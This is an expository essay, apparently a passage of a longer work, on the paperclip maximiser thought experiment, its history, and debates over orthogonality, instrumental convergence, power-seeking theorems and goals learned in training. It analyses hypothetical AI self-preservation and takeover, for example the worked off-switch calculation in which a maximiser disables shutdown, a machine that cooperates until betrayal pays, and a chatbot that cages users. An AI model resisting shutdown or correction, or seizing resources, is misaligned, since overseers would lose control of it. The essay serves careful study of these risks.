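# The paperclip maximiser: would a single-minded optimiser diverge from what its designers intended?

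## The two scenarios of 2003 and the terms they use

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine, far more intelligent than any human, whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to ask whether a machine could do enormous harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, and whether its designers would foresee that harm. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI safety researcher, both wrote about such a machine in 2003. It has since become the standard thought experiment on the subject, although not everyone who cites it is describing the same accident.

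LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on a web forum that has hosted much of the debate, starts with a machine of roughly human abilities. It might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. It would also improve its own intelligence, because a cleverer machine gets more paperclips, and each improvement would make the next one easier. Eventually it would be far cleverer than people and would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Everyone dies in this story, though the machine acts without any malice. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the reason in a line that many others have repeated: "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The machine never changes its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped pursuing them.

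Hardly anyone expects the paperclip scenario to happen exactly as described. Paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and because people don't have the strong feelings about paperclips that they have about curing cancer or winning a war.

### Two texts, a few months apart

The earliest known mention is a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. A commenter on LessWrong later copied the passage there. Yudkowsky had been writing about hostile AIs, and he said he would be less disturbed if he thought they would have any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this looks stupid to us only because we judge it with the whole of human morality. He did not explain where the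 machine came from, who built it, or why its goal would be to make paperclips.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published that summer, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he lists how it would differ from earlier technologies. One difference is that artificial minds need not have human motives. People seldom make willing slaves, he observes, but a superintelligence might have the service of humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to rebel. It might just as well have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. At this point, Bostrom is using the example to broaden the reader's idea of what a mind could be like, not to describe an accident.

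The accidental scenario comes three sections later, where Bostrom discusses the risks of building a superintelligence at all. The main risk he describes is a failure to give it philanthropy as its highest goal. Its creators might build it to serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals. He illustrates the mistake by returning to the paperclip example, in which the machine converts the Earth, and then space, into places for making paperclips. He also mentions a less obvious failure, a world that we might now judge desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to human life.

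Between the two passages, Bostrom explains why such a machine would keep its goal. If your top goal is X, you judge every option by what it does for X. Turning yourself into someone who wants Y instead would make X less likely, so you will not rationally do it. Bostrom offers this as reassurance, since a machine that starts out friendly will not choose to become unfriendly. But the argument applies equally to a machine that starts out wanting paperclips, which is why a mistake in the first goal matters so much to him. He limits the argument to machines with a definite goal-structure and a clearly identified top goal. He grants that it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and shifting desires and may have no top goal.

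It is unclear who thought of paperclips first, and it matters little. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message. But conference papers are submitted well in advance, so he may have written his before March. They also knew each other's work. In March 1999, in an Extropians thread about Yudkowsky's plans for AI, someone doubted that so powerful a machine would care about its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied, in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, that if it were even slightly better off with ours, we could all be dead. That reply contains half of the paperclip story, though it doesn't mention paperclips. His 2003 paper cites two works by Yudkowsky but credits nobody for the paperclip example.

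Yudkowsky remembers sending an earlier and fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to whoever could find it, but none has turned up. Much of the detailed dating comes from a LessWrong user who had an AI model search the archives. The model dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, to June 2004, but Yudkowsky was arguing about paperclips there on 15 February 2004. The model's dates therefore need some caution, since its search could also have missed older messages.

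### The terms and the formal version

An optimiser is a system that picks the available action with the highest expected score. The scores come from its utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. A paperclip maximiser is an optimiser whose utility function counts only paperclips. Saying that it "wants" paperclips means that it chooses actions by this count, and implies nothing about feelings.

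Yudkowsky gives the count a precise form. Utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If n paperclips ever exist, and the first lasts d₁ seconds, the next d₂ seconds and so on, then

U = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Ten paperclips that each last a hundred seconds score 1,000 in total, the same as one paperclip that lasts a thousand seconds. The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long, so another paperclip always raises the machine's score. Nothing else affects the score, so a universe full of people and a universe without any score the same if they contain the same paperclips for the same time.

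The machine cannot know for certain what will follow from an action, so it works with expected utility. It considers each history w that the universe might take after action a, multiplies the utility of that history by the probability it assigns to it, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

The machine then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose one action will certainly yield 1,000 paperclips, while another has a one in ten chance of yielding 20,000 and otherwise yields none, and all the paperclips would last equally long. The gamble's total is 2,000 and the certain action's is 1,000, so the machine gambles, although it will probably end up with no paperclips. The probabilities are the machine's own estimates and may be wrong.

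No physical machine could evaluate every possible action in this way, but Yudkowsky allows for a bounded maximiser, which evaluates only some of its options. It is a paperclip maximiser if, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

Yudkowsky gives the same definition without symbols in an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris. His research institute, MIRI, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He uses two questions of fact: how many paperclips would result from following a given policy, and which policy leads to a very large number of them. A system that keeps answering these questions and then follows the policy it finds is a paperclip maximiser. It needs no opinion about what it ought to do, but to answer the questions well about the real world,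 it would have to know nearly everything that matters in it.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. The argument on SL4 in February 2004 depended on this difference. Keith Henson, another member of the list, supposed that a paperclip machine might start thinking about what paperclips are for, then switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, which do a better job, and eventually give up on fastening paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Paperclips are an instrumental goal for Henson, as for any office worker, so a better way of keeping documents together makes them pointless. They are the machine's final goal, so it can understand what people use them for and still have no reason to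 act on that knowledge.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky assumed a design that keeps what the machine knows separate from what it wants, so that learning makes it better at pursuing its goal without changing the goal. He guessed that Henson was thinking of a different design, such as "reinforcement on neural nets", where knowledge and wants are not cleanly separate. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and developers train them partly by reinforcement.

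Developers train a network of this kind rather than writing a goal into it line by line. They have it attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the numbers inside the network a little at a time so that later attempts score better. In reinforcement learning, the score is called the reward. Nobody can measure "what people want" directly, so the reward is usually based on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, the later version of the forum's entry, gives the example of smiles as a proxy for happiness. People who smile are often happy, but a machine that optimised only for smiles could get more of them by rearranging everyone's face or covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

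This can go wrong in two ways. The designers may specify or reward something other than what they want, such as smiles instead of happiness. This is called a wrongly specified goal, or outer misalignment. Alternatively, training may leave the system with a goal other than the one it was trained on, which is called a wrongly learned goal, or inner misalignment. This could happen even if the designers measured happiness perfectly and rewarded exactly that, because the system might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied happiness in the training examples. The distinction matters because better instructions would fix a wrongly specified goal but would not help if the system never adopted the goal in the instructions.

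Bostrom's programmers, with their mistake in designing the goal system, have specified a goal wrongly. Which fault did Yudkowsky mean?

### From paperclips to squiggles

For some years he has insisted that he meant the other scenario. In a comment from November 2015 or later (it mentions TensorFlow, a software library that Google released that month), he described researchers who train an AI to do something sensible, perhaps to obey orders safely, and end up with a machine whose utility function nobody chose. A tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip might satisfy that function best per unit of matter. Such a machine, he wrote, "does not come from a paperclip factory AI".

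He told Harris the same in February 2018. By his account, somebody had asked what right we have to constrain things smarter than ourselves, since they would surely create something worthwhile in our place. He answered that a superintelligence might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" and fill the future with something worthless, however broad-minded we tried to be. According to MIRI's transcript, he said the factory version came later, as people passed the story on. That version also makes the danger depend on somebody's stupidity, and he does not think the people at Google would be stupid enough to tell an AI to make paperclips. He worries that it is technically difficult to get any particular goal into a machine and keep it there. He said the example was his own, as far as he knew, but added that "It could still be Bostrom".

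He repeated the point about tiny molecular structures in a tweet in December 2018. In October 2022 he complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the example, and in the conversation that followed he called the lesson they had drawn from it "false and not valuable". This puzzled at least one reader, who pointed out on LessWrong that nearly every introduction to the subject uses paperclips in that way.

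The early texts support part of Yudkowsky's account. The March 2003 message makes the point about worth, since it treats the apparent stupidity of endless paperclips as a fact about human morality that would not stop the machine. It doesn't discuss how the machine got its goal. In February 2004 Yudkowsky told Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course", which sounds more like advice to someone choosing a goal than a warning that the machine will learn a goal nobody chose. He made the remark in passing and may well have had wrongly learned goals in mind too, but for now the claim that they were the original lesson rests on his memory.

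By the spring of 2023 LessWrong had sided with Yudkowsky and renamed its entry. In the new usage, a squiggle maximiser is an optimiser whose goal formed in training and for which the best possible outcome is a universe of tiny, worthless molecular shapes. The entry's successive versions show some uncertainty about the history. They credited the example first to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky around 2003, and finally to Yudkowsky alone, for his message to the Extropians list. The entry also replaced a flat statement about "the originally intended lesson" with a statement that Yudkowsky has since said what the intended lesson was, which is all that anyone can document.

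Readers objected on the entry's discussion page. One commenter on LessWrong argued that a squiggle maximiser is "a different idea" from a paperclip maximiser, not a new name for it. Even if the two began as the same thing, the commenter argued, that is only etymology and does not settle what the words should mean now. Another agreed, thought the paperclip story was a good one for newcomers, and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles are a likelier outcome than paperclips or anything else. A third asked whether every superintelligence with a wrongly learned goal must be a squiggle maximiser, or only some are.

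The objectors are right that both ideas deserve a name. Bostrom described his accident scenario in print in 2003, and it would be a coherent worry even if he had borrowed the paperclips and misunderstood them. As for the third commenter's question, a wrongly learned goal need not involve molecules and could be for something large, complicated, or partly good.

The formal definition fits both stories because it starts from a machine that already has its utility function. It doesn't cover how likely such a machine is, and people disagree about that. Yudkowsky told Harris that he often meets two reactions. People who respect intelligence can believe in a very powerful AI but cannot see why anything so clever would bother with paperclips. Others think of AI as lifeless machinery, so they accept that it might pursue paperclips but refuse to believe it could become so powerful. Harris had heard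 both reactions on his podcast, the first from the physicist David Deutsch, who expected our machines to inherit our values and improve on them, as children do, and the second from the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who proposed unplugging the machine or shooting it.

These reactions reflect several separate disagreements. People disagree about whether great intelligence can go with a worthless goal, whether almost any goal without a limit would put people in danger, and whether training produces the goal that the designers had in mind. They also disagree about whether a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what its designers meant, and whether it would care. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we might ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind our requests. The remaining disagreements are about whether a machine must be conscious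 to be dangerous, whether real AI systems pursue any single goal in the way the formula describes, and what happens if they do and the goal is nearly right.

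## The case that almost any unlimited goal endangers people

Bostrom (2003) told the paperclip story in a few lines and gave only part of the reasoning behind it. He gave the rest in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defended two general claims about intelligent machines and combined them in his conclusion. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have a goal that gives no weight to people.
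2. For most final goals, an agent does better if it has more resources, stays in operation and keeps its goal unchanged.
3. A machine far abler than people could get these things even if people tried to stop it.
4. People live on resources that the machine could use, and they might switch it off or change its goal.
5. So in many situations such a machine would take what people need to live, or get rid of them as a threat.

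Bostrom calls the claim about intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis, and the claim about useful means the instrumental convergence thesis. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow complains in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom never formulates the whole argument carefully, even in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he hedges most of his claims. The complaint is fair, but each step is definite enough to examine.

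### Any goal can go with any intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. These skills can serve any goal, so he thinks a mind that plans better than any human could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows that a few combinations of intelligence and goal are hard to achieve or sustain. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon stop being intelligent.

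The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs never lead anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact and still want what it wanted before. Bostrom would rather not depend on Hume, and thinks it would be enough for the thesis if a machine had some standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced.

He also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging for his agonies to fall on Tuesdays, and intelligence here means only that kind of skill at achieving goals. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan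 superbly without having the faculty to understand them.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. He thinks a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a guess about engineering, and he offers little argument for it. Gallow argues, sensibly, that a machine trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it might have wanted. So orthogonality by itself should not frighten anybody. It only means that intelligence doesn't guarantee decent aims.

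### Why different goals lead to the same means

Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had already argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, try to keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his Self-Aware Systems website, gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. Even a goal that seems this harmless would give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then win no more games.

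Bostrom adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower sometimes resists. He has in mind the kind of reason people have for filling in their tax returns. They feel no urge to do it, but failing to do it would cause trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want.

An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers gave survival no value. By the 2003 paper's argument, it also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal. Bostrom thinks this reason is more fundamental than the reason to survive for software, which can copy itself or move to another computer. A paperclip maximiser would lose little if an operator deleted one copy of it, as long as the other copies still pursued paperclips. Greater intelligence and better technology also help with most goals,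 as do matter and energy, which an agent with good enough technology can turn into almost anything.

He lists a good many exceptions. An agent might change its own goal to win the trust of possible partners, for instance by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake and letting others check that it does. It might drop part of a complicated goal if that part is hardly ever relevant and costs too much to store. More intelligence is not always worth having either. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain. (Bostrom has noticed something similar in academics who get tenure.)

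Bostrom argues that a machine would have reason to keep acquiring resources because expansion would become extremely easy. Once it can build a probe that copies itself, one successful launch could let it settle a large part of the observable universe, so even resources of slight value would be worth collecting. A machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to build defences for it and computers to plan for it. He makes an exception for agents without such technology, and he also admits that an agent facing rivals of similar power would have strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands.

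Such a machine might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation served its goal. But if it one day expected to produce more digits of pi, or more paperclips, by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate, its behaviour, Bostrom writes, "would instantly take a sinister turn". People could therefore infer little from its earlier good conduct about how it would behave after that day.

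### The off switch

Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps running and none if people shut it down. It puts the chance that they will use its off switch at 10%. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects

0.90 × 1,000,000,000 = 900 million paperclips.

It could also try to disable the switch. It gives the attempt a 5% chance of failing, and failure would leave it with no paperclips at all. If it tries, it expects

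0.95 × 1,000,000,000 = 950 million paperclips.

So it disables the switch. More generally, let N be the number of paperclips it expects if it keeps running, p the chance of shutdown if it leaves the switch alone, and q the chance that its attempt fails. Disabling the switch is better when

(1 − q) × N > (1 − p) × N, which is true whenever q < p.

The condition no longer contains N, so a machine that expects only a thousand paperclips compares the same two probabilities as one that expects many more. N could also count games of chess or cured patients instead of paperclips. The condition also stays the same if the machine has already made some paperclips that will outlast it, as long as the same number would remain after a failed attempt as after an ordinary shutdown.

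The size of the goal starts to matter when disabling the switch uses up resources. Suppose the attempt uses wire that would have made c paperclips, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The machine goes ahead only if c is less than (p − q) × N. In the example, it would give up as many as 50 million paperclips to get rid of the switch. If N were a thousand, it would give up at most 50. An unlimited goal makes N enormous, so the machine would accept almost any such loss for a slightly better chance of staying on.

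The calculation also applies to a change of goal, since a machine reprogrammed to make staples will make no more paperclips. Operators could use the same calculation to protect themselves. If they build a switch that the machine would fail to disable half the time, the machine will leave it alone. But q is the machine's own estimate, and a more capable machine would probably find a better method and a lower q, so Bostrom's argument depends on a machine far more capable than people. The designers could also add a penalty for tampering to the utility function, which the example excludes only by stipulating that nothing but paperclips counts.

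### Why asking for exactly one million may not help

A machine with a limited goal can still have a reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose its utility is 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist at the end and 0 otherwise. The machine makes a million and counts them, but no method of counting is perfect, so it assigns only a 99% probability to the number being right. A second count would raise that to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009 in expected utility, and a third would raise it to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If the machine has no better use for its time and checking has no downside, it will keep checking and acquire more resources to check with. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote about a machine whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips.

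The machine would behave differently if its utility function deducted 0.001 for every recount. The second count would still be worth making, but the third would not, so the machine would stop after two. A limited goal with a penalty for effort might therefore be fairly safe, if the designers penalised everything that could hurt people.

Another remedy is to have the machine stop searching once it finds a plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace this idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent might carry out any plan that passes a threshold. A machine with a threshold of 99% could stop after its first count. They are not sure that such a machine would be safe, because a plan to build a powerful second machine to do the job would also pass the threshold.

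### What the theorems prove

Some people find instrumental convergence obvious. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the Earth into computers to help it find a proof. Others find the idea preposterous, including Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour because cooperation and trade are also useful means to an end. Examples will not settle the disagreement, because each side can choose ones that support its view.

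Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who wrote their paper at MIRI, try to settle the question with a model. They divide the universe into regions. The agent can act in each region, and its actions may use up resources or yield new ones, which it can spend anywhere. Each region gets a score for its final state, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest total. Now suppose that people live in one region, and that its score is the same whatever happens there. Suppose also that the agent can get resources from that region by a plan that replaces whatever it uses, as a solar panel eventually generates as much energy as it took to make. If those resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan includes taking some of them.

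Caring about people a little does not change the result. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without resources from the people's region, U a score it can get elsewhere with them, and Δ the most that events in the people's region can add to or take from the total. The agent still takes resources from the region whenever

U > u + Δ.

If the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the resources and 130 with them, it takes them when Δ is 20, because 130 is more than 100 + 20. When Δ is 40, 130 is less than 100 + 40, so the theorem no longer applies and the agent may leave people in peace.

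The paper also describes a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of slots, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, and its score is the number of 1s in certain regions. In a region that doesn't count towards the score, the agent burns every slot or all but one, provided that the other regions start with enough 0s to turn into 1s. In a region that does count, it turns what it can into 1s and burns what is left. Neither outcome is likely to suit inhabitants who want a particular pattern.

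The proofs are easy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that they will look trivial to readers who already agree with Omohundro. They are useful because anyone who disagrees then has to say what they are assuming. A superintelligence could take the Earth's energy as well as the far larger supply in space, so people who argue that it would leave the Earth alone because space has more would have to show that the Earth is not worth the effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this, since a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and the plants and other living matter on it hold perhaps a hundred million more. Likewise, those who expect machines to trade with us have to show that a machine would gain more from trade than from force, which is plausible only while it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

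But the general theorem proves less than the discussion around it suggests. It guarantees that the agent will take at least one action that yields new resources, which could mean carrying off a few stones. The agent strips nearly everything in the Bit Universe, where the rules make nearly every slot worth burning. The model also assumes that the agent is nearly omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the model cannot show when a machine with limited reasoning would start to behave this way.

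In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead fix the environment and vary the goal. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state gives a reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that maximises the discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues ask what optimal policies for different reward functions have in common.

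In a small example, a machine can enter an "off" state, where it stays for ever, or settle permanently in room A or room B, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three places. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, so shutting down is best in two cases and staying on is best in four. Any three different rewards would give the same result. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the assignments.

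The theorem extends this to larger environments. Suppose action A leaves the agent more options than action B, and A's options include a relabelled copy of B's. Then, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour A as favour B. Turner and colleagues mean this when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open and, in many environments, avoiding shutdown.

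They define the power of a state s as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale for every γ. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to a second one and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

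Turner and colleagues make no claim about when machines might seek power on a large scale, and they leave it to later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to systems that have learned their behaviour. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that their most alarming suggestion is an unproven conjecture. It holds that agents who care about the distant future almost as much as the present will gather resources to the detriment of everyone else.

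Thorstad also objects to predicting a machine's behaviour by counting states. In his example, designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a vast network of connected states that the machine can't leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the options outside it, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. If we accept this, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. Thorstad is inclined to say instead that a clever machine would see that all these states are much alike and treat Dreamland as it would treat being off. In that case, we can infer little from the number of states about what the machine will do.

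I think the second answer is clearly better for a paperclip maximiser, which would stay out of Dreamland because it has no paperclips.

This is consistent with the theorem, which is about most reward functions and not any particular one. But what counts as "most" depends on how the modeller has divided the world into states.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about the machines people will build by shuffling rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't hold his actual values by luck, because his upbringing pushed him firmly towards them. Training might do the same for a machine. The model doesn't include training, so we cannot use it to check whether he is right.

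### Useful power and enough power to take over

These objections rely on a distinction that Bostrom's wording blurs. Power might be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and many agents might pursue some power without wanting so much that humanity would permanently lose control. Bostrom moves from usefulness to pursuit in a single sentence, but his conclusion requires pursuit on a catastrophic scale. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, a billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail.

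Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He models those desires as random by giving every complete way the world might go a score, drawn independently and with the same expected value. He then proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, such as disabling an off switch or leaving it alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

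Gallow's result is compatible with the off-switch calculation because Sia and the paperclip maximiser are different machines. The paperclip maximiser cares only about how many paperclips there are, while Sia may care about its means as well as the outcome, and may dislike breaking switches more than it likes anything that would follow. The calculation still holds for the paperclip maximiser, but Gallow's result casts doubt on extending it to "most goals".

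Gallow does find some biases when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever it now prefers. If it changes them, it will end up with a. So it compares the better of two random scores with a third, and if all three come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow accepts that Bostrom was right about goal preservation, at least in many decisions. He also finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that give it more choices later.

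Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. For example, suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

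Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is partly a reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the thesis and tries to say exactly how much. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes, and he assumes that it cares only about outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it offers more in every direction, so that the agent could improve on its best prospects whatever it wanted, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will run some risk to reach it.

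Survival usually fits this description. A machine that stays on can always do nothing, with roughly the same result as being off, or it can do something else. Money and energy fit less well, because few resources help with every goal.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one to a probability of 25%, leaving the other nine with a twelfth each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with any other prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out, whereas in the second it would still face a 1 in 12 chance of it. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent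 among the rest prefers the second position, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of one in nine, so neither position is more powerful for every agent.

The difficulty shrinks as power becomes absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could not do better in any other position, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects most agents that maximise expected utility to be tempted by it, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up too much in the attempt. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many powerful rivals, where no agent can hope for such a position. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be enough to worry about.

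Even then, one agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Conflict starts when agents want different things and won't give way. That would be true of a paperclip maximiser and people, whose bodies contain material it could make into paperclips.

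Thorstad describes one kind of agent that would fit Bostrom's conclusion, an agent that values some goal so highly that the amount it could achieve outweighs the loss of human control. He calls this rapid swamping, and he thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect such agents. If somebody did build one, an unlimited goal would make swamping easy. Suppose the designers add a bonus to the paperclip count, worth a trillion paperclips, for leaving people alive and in charge. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams. If a paperclip weighs a gram and the machine can use only a thousandth of the planet, it can still make 6 × 10²⁴ paperclips, which is six trillion times the bonus. If paperclips stopped counting after the first billion, the bonus would be worth a thousand times as much as all the paperclips that counted.

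## The case that the goal forms in training and differs from the one intended

Bostrom's argument gives reasons to fear a very capable machine with an unlimited goal but doesn't explain how a machine would come to have one. In his story, programmers choose the goal by mistake, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to form in training.

On Yudkowsky's account, the machine itself generates both its goal, which determines how it ranks outcomes, and the arrangement of matter that ranks highest, which it discovers and builds once it is able to. A sweet tooth shows the difference. Prehistoric people who enjoyed sugar found more energy-rich food and were more likely to survive, so their descendants inherited the taste. Much later, people invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives this example in its account of the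 book that Yudkowsky published that year with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The machine's goal corresponds to the sweet tooth, and Yudkowsky's tiny molecular shapes correspond to sucralose. The taste formed long before anyone could have imagined sucralose. Likewise, the machine need not think of the shapes during training, so someone who inspected it then might find no plan to make them.

### From what designers want to what the machine builds

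The whole chain runs as follows.

1. The designers want something.
2. They reward something that they can measure.
3. The system comes to want something that went along with reward during training.
4. The system, now far more capable, brings about whatever state of the world satisfies that want best.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the chain with a chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to keep its users engaged. Suppose the company really wants customers who are glad to use its product. It rewards engagement because that is easy to measure, although a product can be engaging and bad for people. In the simplest version of the story, Mink learns to pursue exactly what the company rewarded. Once it is superintelligent, it keeps people in cages, where they chat with it day and night and express constant delight. The company specified the wrong goal, as in Bostrom's story.

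The book then adds complications. Mink might prefer artificial conversation partners to human ones, in which case it would kill everybody and talk to machines it had built for the purpose. Or strings of nonsense might trigger Mink's internal detector of good conversation more strongly than any real conversation does, much as opioids trigger people's sense of reward, and Mink would then spend eternity receiving nonsense. Training might never have corrected either preference, because an early Mink could only talk to the users it was given.

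Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. Few people dispute that a reward can differ from what the designers want. It is also plausible that the best way to satisfy a goal would look nothing like the training examples, since a more powerful machine has options it lacked before. Most of the dispute is over the claim that the system will form a goal other than what earned the reward. The argument also assumes that the system ends up with one stable goal, and that this goal has no limit.

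Yudkowsky's comment disowning the paperclip factory contains a longer version. Researchers build a system in which some neural networks modify others, and they train it by gradient descent, which makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to improve its score. They find and fix several alarming behaviours. Then the system seems to settle down, but only because it now understands people well enough to predict what earns reward and what they don't want to hear. The researchers mistake this for success and make the system larger. Its final goal might develop from a criterion that was once about a reward counter on a computer chip.

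When a researcher later quoted the passage on LessWrong, a reader thought it very improbable that the goal would favour a tiny molecule shaped like a paperclip. The researcher agreed, said that Yudkowsky would too, and called the molecule just an example. The researcher argued that the goal comes out of a long process that nobody yet understands, and that much depends on the order in which the system learns things. One participant doubted that the order matters so much, since whether children love their families doesn't depend much on what they're taught at primary school. The researcher replied that what young people study later often does affect whether they go on to work for homeless shelters or for a political party. Both can be right about people, but neither had evidence on whether a machine's concern for humans is more like love of family or more like a choice of career.

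### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes how one optimiser might produce another. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A chess program that compares possible moves fits this definition, unlike a list of memorised answers. Gradient descent searches for a network that earns reward, and that network may itself be an optimiser.

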